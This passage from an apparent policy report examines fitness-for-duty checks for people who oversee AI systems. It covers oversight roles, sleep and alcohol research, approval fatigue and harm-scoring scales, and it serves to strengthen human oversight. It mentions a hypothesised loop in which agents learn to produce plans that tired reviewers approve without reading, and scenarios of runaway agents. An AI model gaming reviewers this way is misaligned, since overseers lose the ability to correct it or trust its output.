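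Guarding model weights differs from the other tasks because a mistake may be impossible to undo. An engineer can stop a running agent, and a company can withdraw a model that it runs on its own servers, but nobody can reliably recall a stolen copy of the weights. Safeguards therefore have to work before the file leaves the company's systems. The register should name the people who grant access, move the files and would notice an unusually large transfer.

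Several of these tasks protect against lapses in the others. The person who signs off a release can catch an error made by the person who set the safeguards, and the monitor can catch what both of them missed. This protection is weaker than it looks if all three people have worked through the same weekend to meet a launch date. The register should therefore record when people do each task as well as who does it.

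### Describing the oversight posts

"Watch the system and intervene" is too vague for an entry in the register. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a framework for describing oversight posts more exactly. The framework came out of a 2025 seminar in Germany with researchers from computer science, psychology, philosophy and law.

The framework separates the task layer, where an AI system does work with or without a human user, from the oversight layer, where people monitor that work and step in. One person can belong to both layers. A radiologist who reads a scan with AI is a user, and becomes an overseer when she notices that the AI is wrong and overrides it.

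Gaube and colleagues then divide oversight into three layers:

- Real-time oversight, in which people watch individual outputs and correct or halt them before they do harm.
- Systemic oversight, in which people look for patterns across many cases and retrain the system or change how others use it.
- Compliance oversight, in which people enforce regulations and contracts.

People in each layer go through the same cycle of monitoring, assessing the risk, deciding and intervening. The framework includes a template in which an organisation records, for each layer, the purpose of the oversight, the tools that support it, how overseers decide and what they can do. The organisation also records the overseers' abilities, authority, responsibilities and intentions.

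Filling in the template can expose gaps nobody had noticed. In the paper's example, a company uses AI to score recorded job interviews. When the researchers wrote down the roles and decision thresholds, they found a risk that two official overseers would each leave a problem to the other. An AI developer could easily have the same trouble with an alert that goes to both the security and research teams.

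The company has to look at each task before designating a post, whatever layer the post belongs to, because people outside real-time oversight may also have to be alert at a particular moment. In the paper's air traffic control case, the people responsible for systemic oversight may have to switch to a backup system during a serious incident, and compliance staff can restrict access to a system immediately. Other tasks outside real-time oversight are less urgent. A reviewer who looks at monthly error rates, for example, can usually correct a bad morning's work in the afternoon.

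None of the template's four headings for overseers covers whether they are rested and well, or who replaces them when they are not. Gaube and colleagues present their bullet points as examples and invite users to add others, so an employer could add the post's working hours, whether its holder works alone, and who takes over. In one of the worked cases, the air traffic controller already has to consider her own mental capacity and workload when she judges a risk.

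The evidence for the framework is limited. The researchers applied it to four domains, and teams of co-authors filled in the templates themselves. This shows that people can use the framework, but not that organisations using it have fewer accidents. Gaube and colleagues also concede that real-time oversight, their main subject, may be infeasible when many AI agents interact. People may need to set limits on such systems beforehand, which would make those who set the limits more important than those who monitor the systems in real time.

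A small study suggests why the description of a post has to be specific. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked four groups of three people to oversee an AI system that graded student tests. Participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every test, which they found ineffective and frustrating. Among other things, they wanted a clearer idea of their role and tasks. A study of twelve people marking tests is weak evidence about control rooms, but their situation resembles that of an employee told to "review the AI's output" without being told which errors matter.

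### The tasks at organisations that use AI

Deployers, the organisations that use AI systems, can ask the same six questions, but someone else often has part of the answer.

A company that runs driverless vehicles would list what its remote drivers and remote assistants do. The question about stopping should also identify anyone who can order the whole fleet off the road, for example when flooding closes several streets. A fleet manager who doesn't answer the phone may affect hundreds of vehicles, far more than a remote assistant who gives one vehicle bad advice. Delay matters even for simple requests, because a vehicle waiting for advice might have stopped on a level crossing.

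Gaube and colleagues use the example of a hospital where AI helps read head scans. The system flags suspected bleeding, moves urgent cases up the queue and drafts a report, which a radiologist checks, corrects and signs. A tired radiologist could accept a false all-clear. She could also take too long to reach a patient whom the system wrongly placed low in the queue, and the patient could be harmed before she looks at the scan. The inventory should also include the IT staff, who have to notice when images sometimes fail to reach the AI server, and the senior radiologists and safety staff, who can suspend the system.

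In air traffic control, AI tools can forecast traffic 20 to 30 minutes ahead, predict each aircraft's path, warn of collisions and recommend ways to avoid them. According to the paper, a controller oversees these tools as part of her normal work, whenever she accepts or rejects a recommendation. Her supervisor watches the workload across sectors and can split a busy one or switch off a faulty tool. Nobody can pause an aircraft in flight, so doing nothing is rarely safe. The paper also says that oversight can fail when the division of responsibilities between controller and supervisor is unclear.

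By contrast, most organisations carefully monitor an engineer's updates to the collision software and often require several weeks of simulation without an incident before an update goes live. If the simulations are good, a mistake the engineer makes late at night has little chance of reaching an aircraft.

Some tasks will belong to people whom no employer can designate for fitness-for-duty checks. Another case in the paper is an automated insulin pump, which a person with diabetes oversees in daily life. The pump often works while its owner is asleep, and if it gives far too much insulin, the owner may lose consciousness. Rules about fitness for duty can't help with that, so the manufacturer has to design the pump to stay safe when its owner can't respond.

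### People the first list leaves out

The first version of a register usually describes an ordinary weekday with everybody present, and contractors are the easiest people to miss. The Energy Institute reports that lists drawn from maintenance records can omit specialist contractors' work, and wants companies to screen those tasks like any others. An AI developer may pay an outside firm to test its models, run its servers or sort its alerts at night. If the firm's employee configures the test environment, the risk is the same as if Mara had done it, but the developer may not know how many hours that employee has worked.

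Task lists also often miss night cover. In the head-scan case, the hospital may send its out-of-hours work to an outside company that uses a different AI system. The hospital then has two oversight posts, with different tools and people, although its organisation chart shows only one. An AI developer may have six people watching alerts during the day and one at night. The day staff can cover for a colleague who is ill or drowsy, but the night monitor has nobody to step in, so the night post needs its own entry.

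HSE tells its inspectors to ask how control rooms manage breaks, sickness and absence, and whether the operator ever has to leave the room unattended. It also asks about deputies, such as a production supervisor who stands in for a control-room operator. The supervisor may need extra training to stay competent, and may have two jobs to do at once in an emergency. In an AI company, the deputy might be a team leader who takes the on-call phone twice a year. The register should include her because she can do as much harm on those nights as the regular engineer. The Quebec bus company covered mechanics who drove "from time to time" for the same reason.

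A lapse during shift handover can also cause harm. HSE expects the outgoing crew to tell the incoming crew, both in person and in writing, about any safety devices the outgoing crew has switched off, and expects someone to check the log against the equipment. If a day engineer silences an alert and goes home without mentioning it, even a well-rested night monitor could miss a problem that the alert would have flagged.

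Managers who can overrule a stop are probably the hardest people to get onto the list, partly because they may be the ones who approve it. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) maps how an attacker could undermine oversight, and its diagram includes a "superior", such as the company's management, who receives reports from the oversight staff and sends them instructions. This line of authority also matters when there is no attacker. An overseer with a working stop button may still lack what Sterz and colleagues call causal power if a superior can quickly reverse the decision.

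Suppose the on-call engineer stops an agent at three in the morning and phones the research director, who has been drinking at a wedding. The director thinks the alarm is false and tells the engineer to restart the agent. The engineer was sober and did the right thing, but the director made the final decision. The register should therefore list restarting a system separately from stopping it, and name everyone who can order a restart. The company can then decide whether to check the director's fitness or remove the director's power to overrule a stop at night. Removing that power would be cheaper and less intrusive.

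## How fatigue, alcohol, drugs and illness affect oversight work

The register of tasks shows when an AI company depends on someone who may be tired, ill or drunk. How much worse that person would do the job depends on the abilities it requires. A night monitor has to keep paying attention, tell real alarms from false ones, react quickly, and be willing to interrupt a system before having all the evidence. Researchers have often measured attention and speed in tired people, but willingness to interrupt is much harder to study in a laboratory.

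### A long day compared with alcohol

Sleep researchers have compared fatigue with alcohol because most people have some idea of what a legal alcohol limit means. Dawson and Reid (1997), in *Fatigue, alcohol and performance impairment*, concluded that moderate fatigue impairs people more than drinking to the legal limit does. On their test of hand-eye coordination, about 18 hours awake had the same effect as a blood alcohol concentration (BAC) of 0.05%, the Australian limit for drivers.

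Williamson, Feyer and colleagues (2000), in *Development of Measures of Fatigue*, extended the comparison to eight tests. Their 39 participants were 20 long-haul truck drivers and 19 other people from a freight company and the Australian army. Each participant stayed awake for 28 hours on one occasion and drank measured doses of alcohol on another, up to a BAC of about 0.1%.

One of the tests is a lot like watching a screen of alerts. Twenty-four dots in a ring flash one after another for 15 minutes, and the participant has to press a button whenever a dot fails to flash, which happens 15 times. The table gives average results for this test and two others.

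| Measure | 2 hours awake | 18 hours awake | 22 hours awake | No alcohol | 0.05% BAC | 0.1% BAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing flashes noticed, out of 15 | 12.8 | 9.9 | 7.0 | 12.6 | 10.9 | 7.8 |
| False alarms | 2.2 | 2.9 | 4.2 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 4.5 |
| Time to react to a missing flash (milliseconds) | 1,020 | 1,225 | 1,511 | 958 | 1,094 | 1,361 |
| Simple reaction time (milliseconds) | 494 | 521 | 540 | 489 | 534 | 566 |
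| Logic questions answered correctly, out of 32 | 21.6 | 22.8 | 22.5 | 23.2 | 21.9 | 20.1 |

After 22 hours awake, participants failed to report more than half of the missing flashes. They also pressed the button more often when no flash was missing. Because both kinds of error increased, tired participants seem to have become worse at telling whether a flash was missing. If they had only become more reluctant to press the button, false alarms would have fallen. A company therefore can't solve the problem by telling tired monitors to raise the alarm more readily, since they would also raise more false alarms.

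Sleep loss barely affected the logic test and had no reliable effect on a letter-search test. Alcohol made people less accurate at both. When participants matched symbols to digits, sleep loss slowed them down but didn't cause more mistakes. Fatigue therefore does the most damage to work that consists of waiting for something to happen, while alcohol also impairs thinking a problem through.

### How far the comparison holds

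Williamson and Feyer (2000) also reported the experiment in a medical journal, in *Moderate sleep deprivation produces impairments in cognitive and motor performance*. The experiment's best-known result is that after 17 to 19 hours without sleep, people did as badly on some tests as they did at a blood alcohol concentration of 0.05%, or worse. The result depended on the test. The paper's table shows that participants noticed fewer missing flashes after 18 hours awake than at 0.05%, but their simple reactions took between 18 and 22 hours to become as slow as at 0.05%.

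The figure of 17 to 19 hours also leaves out people who coped well, because Williamson and colleagues averaged only the participants whose results went from better than the alcohol benchmark to worse during the evening and night. The averages in the table don't depend on that selection, so they are a better guide to a whole team.

Time of day also complicates the comparison. Participants woke at about 5:45 a.m., so they reached 18 hours awake just before midnight, when the body is preparing for sleep anyway, but they took the alcohol tests in the morning. A night monitor who gets up at 4 p.m. reaches 18 hours awake at 10 the next morning, and we can't tell from the experiment how well she would perform then.

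In *Qualitative similarities in cognitive impairment associated with 24 h of sustained wakefulness*, Falleti, Maruff and colleagues (2003) criticised earlier comparisons of sleep loss with alcohol because participants improve with practice and because of the statistic researchers used to measure change. Williamson and colleagues had given everyone a three-hour practice session, which should have reduced the practice effect. Falleti and colleagues controlled for practice more carefully and still found similarities between the effects of 24 hours awake and a BAC of 0.05%, so the basic comparison holds, though the exact number of hours is doubtful.

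In some driving studies, sleep loss also impaired people about as much as alcohol, or more. According to *Effects of stimulant drugs on actual and simulated driving*, people who had gone a night without sleep weaved within their lane about as much as drivers with a BAC of 0.08% had in an earlier study. Many of the tests on real roads ended early because the driver was too tired. In a simulator study of 30 people, *The impact of sleep deprivation and alcohol on driving* found that sleep loss slowed combined braking and lane-changing reactions by 0.63 seconds, while alcohol slowed them by 0.12 seconds.

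A tired person may not look drunk. In *Sleep Deprivation Does Not Mimic Alcohol Intoxication on Field Sobriety Testing*, Citek, Elmont and colleagues (2011) gave 29 adults the tests that police use on suspected drunk drivers, once after a full night's rest and once after at least 24 hours awake. They found that lack of sleep did not mimic drunkenness on these tests. A supervisor who has learned to look for slurred speech and an unsteady walk could easily clear someone who is too tired to monitor a screen.

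### Two weeks of short nights

Sleeping six hours a night for weeks is more common than staying up for 28 hours. Researchers compared the effects of short sleep and no sleep in experiments with 48 healthy adults aged 21 to 38. Some spent eight, six or four hours in bed each night for 14 nights, and others went three nights without sleep. Performance in the four-hour and six-hour groups got steadily worse. By the end, some of their deficits were as large as those after one or two nights without sleep.

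The participants hardly noticed their decline. Their sleepiness ratings rose at first and then almost levelled off while their performance kept getting worse, and the ratings didn't differ clearly between the four-hour and six-hour groups. Lapses of attention increased in proportion to the total time people had spent awake beyond about 15.8 hours a day. Someone who gets up at seven passes that point shortly before eleven at night.

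According to *Predicting vigilance vulnerability during 1 and 2 weeks of sleep restriction*, people who slept five hours a night and people who slept six and a half lost vigilance equally fast in the first week. In the second week, lapses in the five-hour group increased more than twice as fast as before, while the other group kept declining at about the same rate. If a company asks its engineers for a week of short nights before a launch and then extends it to two, it could more than double their loss of vigilance.

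One good night's sleep doesn't fully reverse the effects of a long-standing sleep debt. In another experiment, ten hours in bed brought people with this debt back to normal on an attention test, but only for the first several hours after waking. Their performance then declined much faster than it would have without the debt, especially at night. A monitor in this condition could do well on a test at the start of her shift and be unfit for work by four in the morning.

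Tired people sometimes know that they are tired. In *The Effect of Sleep Loss on Retrospective Metacognitive Judgements*, sleep-deprived participants tended to perform worse than rested participants on five cognitive tests, and they also rated their own performance differently. In the driving study, people who felt more impaired generally were more impaired, but they thought sleep loss and alcohol had affected them equally when sleep loss had done more harm. People seem to notice the effects of one bad night fairly well but misjudge their impairment late in a fortnight of poor sleep. An employer can reasonably act when somebody reports being too tired to work, but shouldn't assume that everyone who hasn't reported fatigue is fit.

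People also differ greatly in how much sleep loss impairs them. Van Dongen, Baynard and colleagues (2004), in *Systematic interindividual differences in neurobehavioral impairment from sleep loss*, found that this vulnerability is a stable trait. In a simulated space mission described in *Changes in performance and bio-mathematical model performance predictions*, the crew's attention was worse after five hours of sleep than after eight, but the difference was not significant among the best-performing third. A limit on hours that suits the average engineer will therefore be too strict for some people and too lax for others. Letting people exempt themselves wouldn't fix this, because they can't reliably tell which group they are in.

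### Deciding to stop a system

None of the tests above required a tired person to halt an expensive system on incomplete evidence, which is often the hardest part of oversight, so the evidence on this is indirect. *Sleep Duration and Executive Function in Adults* summarises research in which sleep-deprived people fell back on habits when the task called for a deliberate choice. For a reviewer who has approved 300 requests in a row, the habit is to approve the next one. The paper also describes a game of inflating a simulated balloon, in which people were worse at judging risk after 36 hours awake.

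*The Role of Sleep and the Effects of Sleep Loss*, a review, lists weaker impulse control, poorer judgement and a lower tolerance for stress among the effects of sleep loss. Fatigue could therefore make people act rashly as well as passively. An exhausted on-call engineer may ignore a real alarm because ignoring alarms is routine, or may panic and shut down the wrong server. An employer that wants to know what happens on its own night shifts will have to run drills at night.

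### Alcohol, drugs, medicines and distress

The evidence on alcohol is the strongest after that on sleep. *Alcohol and Vigilance Performance* (Koelega, 1995) describes a study of real flights, with a safety pilot on board, in which the equivalent of about two pints of beer led to many more procedural errors. The alcohol affected experienced pilots as well as beginners, so long practice may not protect a senior engineer from the effects of two drinks at dinner.

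Alcohol and short sleep make each other worse. According to *Alcohol-Induced Sleepiness and Memory Function*, people who had spent five hours in bed for five nights became as drowsy from one dose of alcohol as people who had spent eight hours in bed did from twice that dose. In a related experiment, volunteers with a blood alcohol concentration of about 0.05% did significantly worse on a driving simulator after four hours in bed than after eight. An engineer on call after a late launch may therefore be unfit to work after an amount of alcohol that would ordinarily have little effect on her.

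People can also be impaired after alcohol has left their blood, when a breathalyser would no longer detect it. *Sleep, Sleepiness, and Alcohol Use* describes young pilots who drank in the evening until their BAC reached 0.10 to 0.12%. More than 14 hours later, with no alcohol left in their blood, they flew a simulator worse than they did after a placebo.

Cannabis tests can produce the opposite error. Traces of the drug remain in the body after its effects wear off, so an employer who ignores the Canadian Human Rights Commission's warning about positive drug tests may remove someone who is fit to work. Neither kind of test can replace a judgement about whether the person can do the task now.

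Part of the danger of stimulants is false confidence. After drinking coffee, the sleep-deprived people in the driving study said they felt less impaired, but they drove worse than before. The coffee may not have caused the decline, since they had also been awake longer. Still, the result is a concern for any night team that relies on coffee to stay fit for duty.

A list of banned substances is too crude a rule for prescribed medicines. Some allergy tablets and painkillers cause drowsiness, but a person with epilepsy may be fit to work only because she takes her medicine every day. The employer needs to know whether the treatment affects the person's ability to do the task, and usually the person and a doctor are best placed to answer that.

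The effect of distress is even harder to measure, because researchers can't expose volunteers to a bereavement the way they can give them a measured dose of alcohol. A monitor who has just learned that her father is dying may be sober and rested but unable to take in what she reads. Her manager can see that somebody else should take the shift without converting her impairment into an equivalent blood-alcohol level.

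### Reviewers who approve too readily

Many AI agents ask a person for permission before they take certain steps. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that users approve one request after another until they stop paying close attention, which it calls "approval fatigue". It summarises its wider claim as "oversight degrades the overseer".

The work is a position paper with no measurements of its own, and the studies it cites vary in quality. Its sources on approval fatigue are a post by the AI company Anthropic about a safer way to skip permission requests, a working paper, an unsigned website and a 2013 study of boredom among people supervising several unmanned vehicles. Anthropic has a commercial interest in such a feature. Experiments on monotony and habit make approval fatigue plausible, but these sources don't establish how quickly it sets in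 or how many failures people miss because of it.

The paper has better support for the claim that people take shortcuts when they supervise agents. It cites a 2026 study of experienced developers who assumed that an agent would do what its plan described, and that code was correct if it passed its tests. Developers can make both assumptions even when they are rested. The paper also cites a study of doctors who became worse at finding abnormalities during colonoscopies after using AI. That study observed doctors at several hospitals without assigning them at random, so other changes may have contributed.

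"Oversight degrades the overseer" combines two problems that need different remedies, fatigue and loss of skill. A reviewer who is tired after three hours of approvals will recover with a break, but sleep won't restore the skill of one who has forgotten how to write the code she reviews. An employer who checks only for fatigue will miss that loss. Mitchell and colleagues do address both, proposing breaks and rotation for fatigue and regular practice without AI for skill.

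The paper also describes a potential feedback loop. A tired reviewer approves a fluent but unsound plan, the developer counts the approval as a success and uses it in training, and the next version of the agent learns to produce plans that people approve without reading. Each step could happen, but the paper doesn't show that the loop has occurred in any deployed system.

Critics may reply that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns a page for someone to judge, while an agent takes actions that someone has to authorise. The difference is real, but their evidence that people are failing to adapt is weaker. It is mostly users' own accounts, plus a study of brain activity in people writing essays with AI.

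If an agent is right 99 times in 100, a careful reviewer will approve about 99 requests in 100, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that she has stopped thinking. Faster reviews may mean that she is bored or that she has learned what to look for. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in the agent's output and counting how many she catches, which would distinguish boredom from skill. Airports similarly show baggage screeners artificial images of weapons among the real X-rays.

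### From the laboratory to an AI company

The experiments on sleep and alcohol fit some AI jobs better than others. A night monitor's work is close to the flashing-dot test, but harder. Signals in the test came about once a minute for 15 minutes, whereas a serious alert may come once a month. People also tend to notice less as a watch goes on, even if they start it fully rested, an effect psychologists call the vigilance decrement. A 15-minute test can't measure how far detection falls over an eight-hour shift, so it probably understates the difficulty of the job.

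A tired code reviewer may reason soundly about the lines she reads but skip one that contains an error. Her work resembles the logic and letter-search tests, on which tired people did about as well as before, but each of those tests took five minutes or less, and most people can concentrate that long when they have to. Reading a long launch file at midnight requires both reasoning and sustained attention.

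Mara's mistake is harder to classify. She left the list of test machines empty at the end of a 16-hour working day, so she had probably been awake for 17 hours or more. The experiments found impairment in people who had been awake that long, but none tested whether people forget a step in a procedure they know well. Mara might have made the same mistake at noon. The evidence justifies limiting launches at that hour as a precaution, but it can't show that fatigue caused her error.

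Engineers woken by an alert are often groggy for a while, an effect researchers call sleep inertia. Any rule that counts hours awake will treat them as fresh because they have only just woken up, yet they may have to make the most important decision of the night in the first few minutes. The company can reduce the danger by having someone who is already awake take the first steps, such as pausing the agent.

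How much fatigue matters at a particular AI company depends on the hours its people work. The company can count the launches, approvals and on-call responses that took place after 11 p.m., and check how soon afterwards the same people were working again. These records are better evidence than a reputation for long weeks. They are also more useful than average hours, which could hide one engineer who handles every late launch. They show whether late work and short breaks are common, though not when anyone slept.

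### Why task design comes first

A fitness check can only preserve the ability a person has when rested. Sterz and colleagues describe the evidence on that ability as mixed. In some studies, people relied too heavily on automated systems and missed their errors, and in others they overrode systems that were right. In some cases, operators caught the system's mistakes. Training and displays of the system's confidence have helped, but not consistently.

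Eliminating fatigue helps less when even rested reviewers catch few failures. The share of failures the company catches rises by *d* × *k* × *t*, where *d* is the share that a rested reviewer catches, *k* is the fraction of those that a tired reviewer would miss, and *t* is the share of reviews that people do while tired.

In the test with the dots, participants noticed 23 percent fewer missing flashes after 18 hours awake, so *k* was about 0.23. Suppose people do a fifth of their reviews in that state. If rested reviewers catch 85 percent of failures, as participants did with the dots, eliminating fatigue would let them catch about four more failures in every 100. If rested reviewers catch only 10 percent, they would catch about one more in every 200.

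Nobody knows whether 0.23 is the right figure for reviewing an agent's work, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on it. Even if tired reviewers caught nothing, a company whose rested reviewers catch 10 percent of failures would catch only two more in 100 by eliminating fatigue. Redesigning the task so that reviewers catch 40 percent would catch about 30 more. It would also quadruple the benefit of rest, because fatigue would make reviewers miss more failures that they could otherwise catch.

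A company can redesign the task in several ways. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that software should check whatever needs no judgement, agents should finish a logical unit of work and present it as a whole, and people should approve only the steps that require them. Sterz and colleagues describe a system that gives a set of possible answers and refers a case to a person only if more than one answer remains. People restricted to that set were more accurate on certain tasks. The participants who had to check student tests at about 15 seconds an answer would have benefited more from a shorter list than from being well rested.

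One reasonable objection to putting design first is that catching even one extra failure may matter a great deal if it would have leaked a model's weights, and a sensible rota imposes little burden. That is a good reason to limit hours during the redesign, but not to start with medical examinations or drug tests, which are much more intrusive for the same small gain.

The other objection is that the arithmetic covers only people who look for someone else's errors. Mara can cause harm herself, and so can an engineer who stops the wrong system. Rested people usually do these tasks correctly, so fatigue or alcohol could account for a larger share of the failures than in review work, and fitness checks may be worth more.

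A company can find out which case it is in by planting errors and measuring how many its reviewers catch when they are rested. If they still catch only one in ten after a redesign, the company shouldn't count their review as a barrier when it classifies roles such as Tom's.

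## Scoring the harm and setting the threshold

Once a company has a register of tasks and some evidence on how fatigue and alcohol affect people, it has to compare very different accidents to decide which roles to designate. An on-call engineer might let an agent damage another firm's servers several times in a decade, while a release approver might make a single, far worse mistake in a whole career. Engineers who certify aircraft, weapons and cars make similar comparisons, and they start by grading the harm.

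### Severity scales in other industries

The US military's system-safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, grades a possible accident as negligible, marginal, critical or catastrophic, then combines the grade with the accident's probability. Lohn (2020) reports in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* that aviation uses five grades, from "no effect" to "catastrophic".

ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for electronic systems, uses three ratings to assess risk. Severity is the injury a failure could cause. Exposure is how likely the car is to be in a situation where the failure would be dangerous. Controllability is whether the driver or someone else could still avoid the harm.

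| Rating | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | No injuries | Light or moderate injuries | Severe injuries, survival probable | Fatal injuries, or survival uncertain | – |
| Exposure | Incredible | Very low probability | Low probability | Medium probability | High probability |
| Controllability | Controllable in general | Simply controllable | Normally controllable | Difficult or impossible to control | – |

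According to *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018), engineers can find the required safety level by adding the three ratings. A total of 10 means level D, the strictest, and totals of 9, 8 and 7 mean C, B and A. A lower total, or a zero on any rating, means no special level. A hazard of the highest severity can therefore get a low level if the dangerous situation is rare or the driver can easily deal with it, as the US road-safety regulator NHTSA explains in a report on lane-centring systems.

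Controllability is the factor most relevant to fitness for duty, because the standard assumes an average driver "in suitable condition". NHTSA doubted that this always holds for cars that steer and control their own speed while the driver watches the road, since some drivers stop watching. It cited one study in which disengaged drivers took about 0.7 seconds to steer after a warning, and others in which drivers needed about ten seconds to turn their attention back to the road. NHTSA therefore assessed these cars twice, once assuming an engaged driver and once assuming a disengaged one. A potentially fatal failure in a common situation is level B if the driver can easily control it, and level D if the driver can't.

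An AI company could easily make the mistake that NHTSA avoided. It might rate a runaway agent as easy to control because a night monitor is watching, then conclude that the monitor's role isn't dangerous enough to need a fitness check. To score the role properly, the company has to assume the monitor is asleep.

### A scale for AI harms

The severity ratings for cars cover only injuries, so an AI company needs a broader scale. The EU AI Act's definition of a "serious incident", which *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) quotes, is a good starting point. The definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment.

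Security breaches need their own category. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk have five days to report a serious breach, including the theft of model weights. They have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure but ten to report a death, so the deadlines don't follow the severity of the harm.

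Legal definitions also only partly grade the severity of harm. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) tested criteria for deciding which AI incidents need an international response. They object that "serious harm to a person's health" assumes a measurable threshold that developers don't have. California's SB 53, a law on frontier models, sets thresholds of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. But a breach that caused documented psychological harm among 10,000 users could fall below both, so these thresholds suit the top of a severity scale better than the bottom.

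The scale below uses the figure of 50 people for its highest level. The other entries are examples that a company would have to adapt.

| Level and weight | Health | Critical services | Security | Rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor (1) | Injury or distress that passes without treatment | A short delay | Entry to a test system with no personal data | A wrong decision that staff correct before it takes effect |
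| Serious (10) | Injury or mental illness that needs hospital care | A hospital loses one system for several hours | Damage to one outside organisation's live systems | One person wrongly loses a job or benefit |
| Major (100) | One or more deaths | A city loses power or emergency calls for a day | Damage to many organisations at once | Unlawful discrimination against thousands of people |
| Extreme (1,000) | Death or serious injury of more than 50 people | A region loses an essential service for weeks | Theft of a model that can help build weapons of mass destruction | A population loses rights that courts can't readily restore |

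Mental illness is in the health column because Gomez and colleagues found that existing scales are bad at rating psychological harm. They assessed ten incidents, including a mass of non-consensual deepfakes and psychological harm from conversations with AI. Regulators had treated both as severe, but on a five-level scale they reached level 3 in several categories and level 4 in none, and the scale had no way to combine ratings across categories. A company should let its assessors raise a harm by one level when it is bad in several columns, provided they write down why.

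Assessors should also count all the harm that follows from a single lapse. According to Gomez and colleagues, the chatbot Grok was producing about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour at the peak of the deepfake incident. If an engineer forgets to turn an image filter back on, the score should cover every image the model produces until somebody notices.

### Why the weights are not the level numbers

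Each weight in the table is ten times the one before, so one major incident counts as much as ten serious ones. A company may prefer other ratios, but it has to choose some. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) analyses a set of AI incidents rated from 0 to 5 on ten kinds of harm, and warns that the ratings put harms in order without making the gaps between levels equal.

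Using level numbers as weights can badly understate the worst harms. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 AI experts to judge risks on a five-level scale. Level 4, "severe", ended at one million deaths, and level 5, "catastrophic", began above that. With weights of 4 and 5, a disaster that killed two million people would count as only a quarter worse than one that killed a few hundred.

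### Speed, reversibility and barriers

Two harms of the same size may differ greatly in how far people can undo them. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) separately rates the severity and persistence of scenarios in which people lose control of AI. Persistence ranges from easily contained to permanent. Gomez and colleagues break reversibility into four stages: containing the problem, regaining control, repairing the technical systems and restoring society to its earlier state.

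If Mara's agent attacks a clinic, her colleagues can probably stop it, revoke its passwords and help the clinic restore its computers, but they can't make patients' records private again if the agent has posted them online. The company should move a harm up a level when people can't undo an important part of it, unless the level already reflects this. The theft of a dangerous model is already at the extreme level, partly because responders can't get beyond trying to contain it.

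How quickly harm can happen affects which barriers count. A weekly review of logs won't stop an agent that can do its damage in ten minutes, though it may help the company learn from the accident. The same review could be a good barrier against a scoring system that slowly becomes unfair to some applicants, if someone can correct the decisions before they take effect.

Several weak barriers can together be strong, but only if they fail for different reasons. Lohn explains that car engineers can meet the strictest level, D, with two level B components, provided the components are properly independent. Two reviewers are not independent if they have both read the same misleading summary or both missed a night's sleep.

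### Estimating the errors that impairment adds

The company can then estimate how many harmful errors impairment would add in a year:

extra uncaught errors a year = critical decisions × share made while impaired × rise in error rate × chance that no barrier catches the error

A critical decision is one where an error could cause the harm the company has graded. The rise in error rate is the impaired rate minus the rested rate. If rested people get 5 decisions in 100 wrong and impaired people get 15 wrong, the rise is 0.10. The experiments on fatigue and alcohol give a rough estimate of this rise for some tasks, and drills can give a better one.

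Multiplying the result by the harm weight gives a score for the role. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Role | Critical decisions a year | Share made while impaired | Rise in error rate | Chance no barrier catches it | Extra uncaught errors a year | Harm weight | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-call responder | 200 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 10 | 5 |
| Researcher whose code is reviewed | 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 10 | 0.5 |
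| Release approver | 10 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 1,000 | 10 |

In this example, impairment adds one uncaught error every two years in the responder's role, one every 20 years in the researcher's and one every 100 years in the approver's. The researcher makes by far the most decisions but has the lowest score, because reviewers catch 99 percent of that role's errors. The approver's role has the highest score only because of its weight.

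That ranking could easily change. If the worst faulty release would cause major rather than extreme harm, the approver's weight falls to 100 and the score to 1, well below the responder's. The approver would tie with the responder at a weight of 500 and with the researcher at a weight of 50. The scores also depend on treating every uncaught error as leading to the worst credible harm. If only one faulty release in ten did so and the others were harmless, the approver's score would again be 1.

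The responder's score is easier to change. Suppose the company adds a second check that catches 80 percent of the errors that get past the existing barriers. The chance that no barrier catches an error falls from 0.5 to 0.1, which lowers the score from 5 to 1 without the company having to ask the responder about sleep or alcohol.

These scores are for whole roles. If ten engineers shared the responder's 200 decisions, each engineer's score would be only 0.5. A company that scored each person separately could take all of them off the list by adding people to the rota, even though the danger to outsiders would be the same.

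The company should also estimate the share of impaired decisions as if it had no fitness programme. Otherwise a good programme would lower the role's score, the role would come off the list, and the company would drop the measures that had kept the score low. The same problem arises in the dispute over halving random tests at US nuclear plants, because the testing itself may be partly why few tests are positive.

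### The case for severity alone

A company could skip estimating how often errors will happen and designate every role whose worst credible harm reaches a certain level. The best argument for this rule is that people know much more about what an error could do than about how likely it is. Lohn quotes MIL-STD-882E's warning that the probability of a single software failure "cannot be based on historical data". Aviation's software standard, DO-178C, sets its levels by the severity of the failure alone. A new AI company has even less history to go on, and its tools may change before it collects any.

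A score based on severity alone is also harder to manipulate. A manager who wants to keep a role off the list can lower the estimated probability from 0.05 to 0.01, and nobody will be able to prove him wrong. He would have a harder time arguing that stolen weapons software would do little damage.

Gomez and colleagues use a similar rule for incidents. In their framework, help with weapons of mass destruction, the theft of model weights and a developer's loss of control all trigger an immediate international response, even before any harm is confirmed. They consider this justified when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single organisation can see both the danger and its results. Their argument only partly supports a severity rule for roles, because it concerns dangerous events that have already occurred, while a release approver's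 fitness would be checked before anything has gone wrong.

### The case for including likelihood

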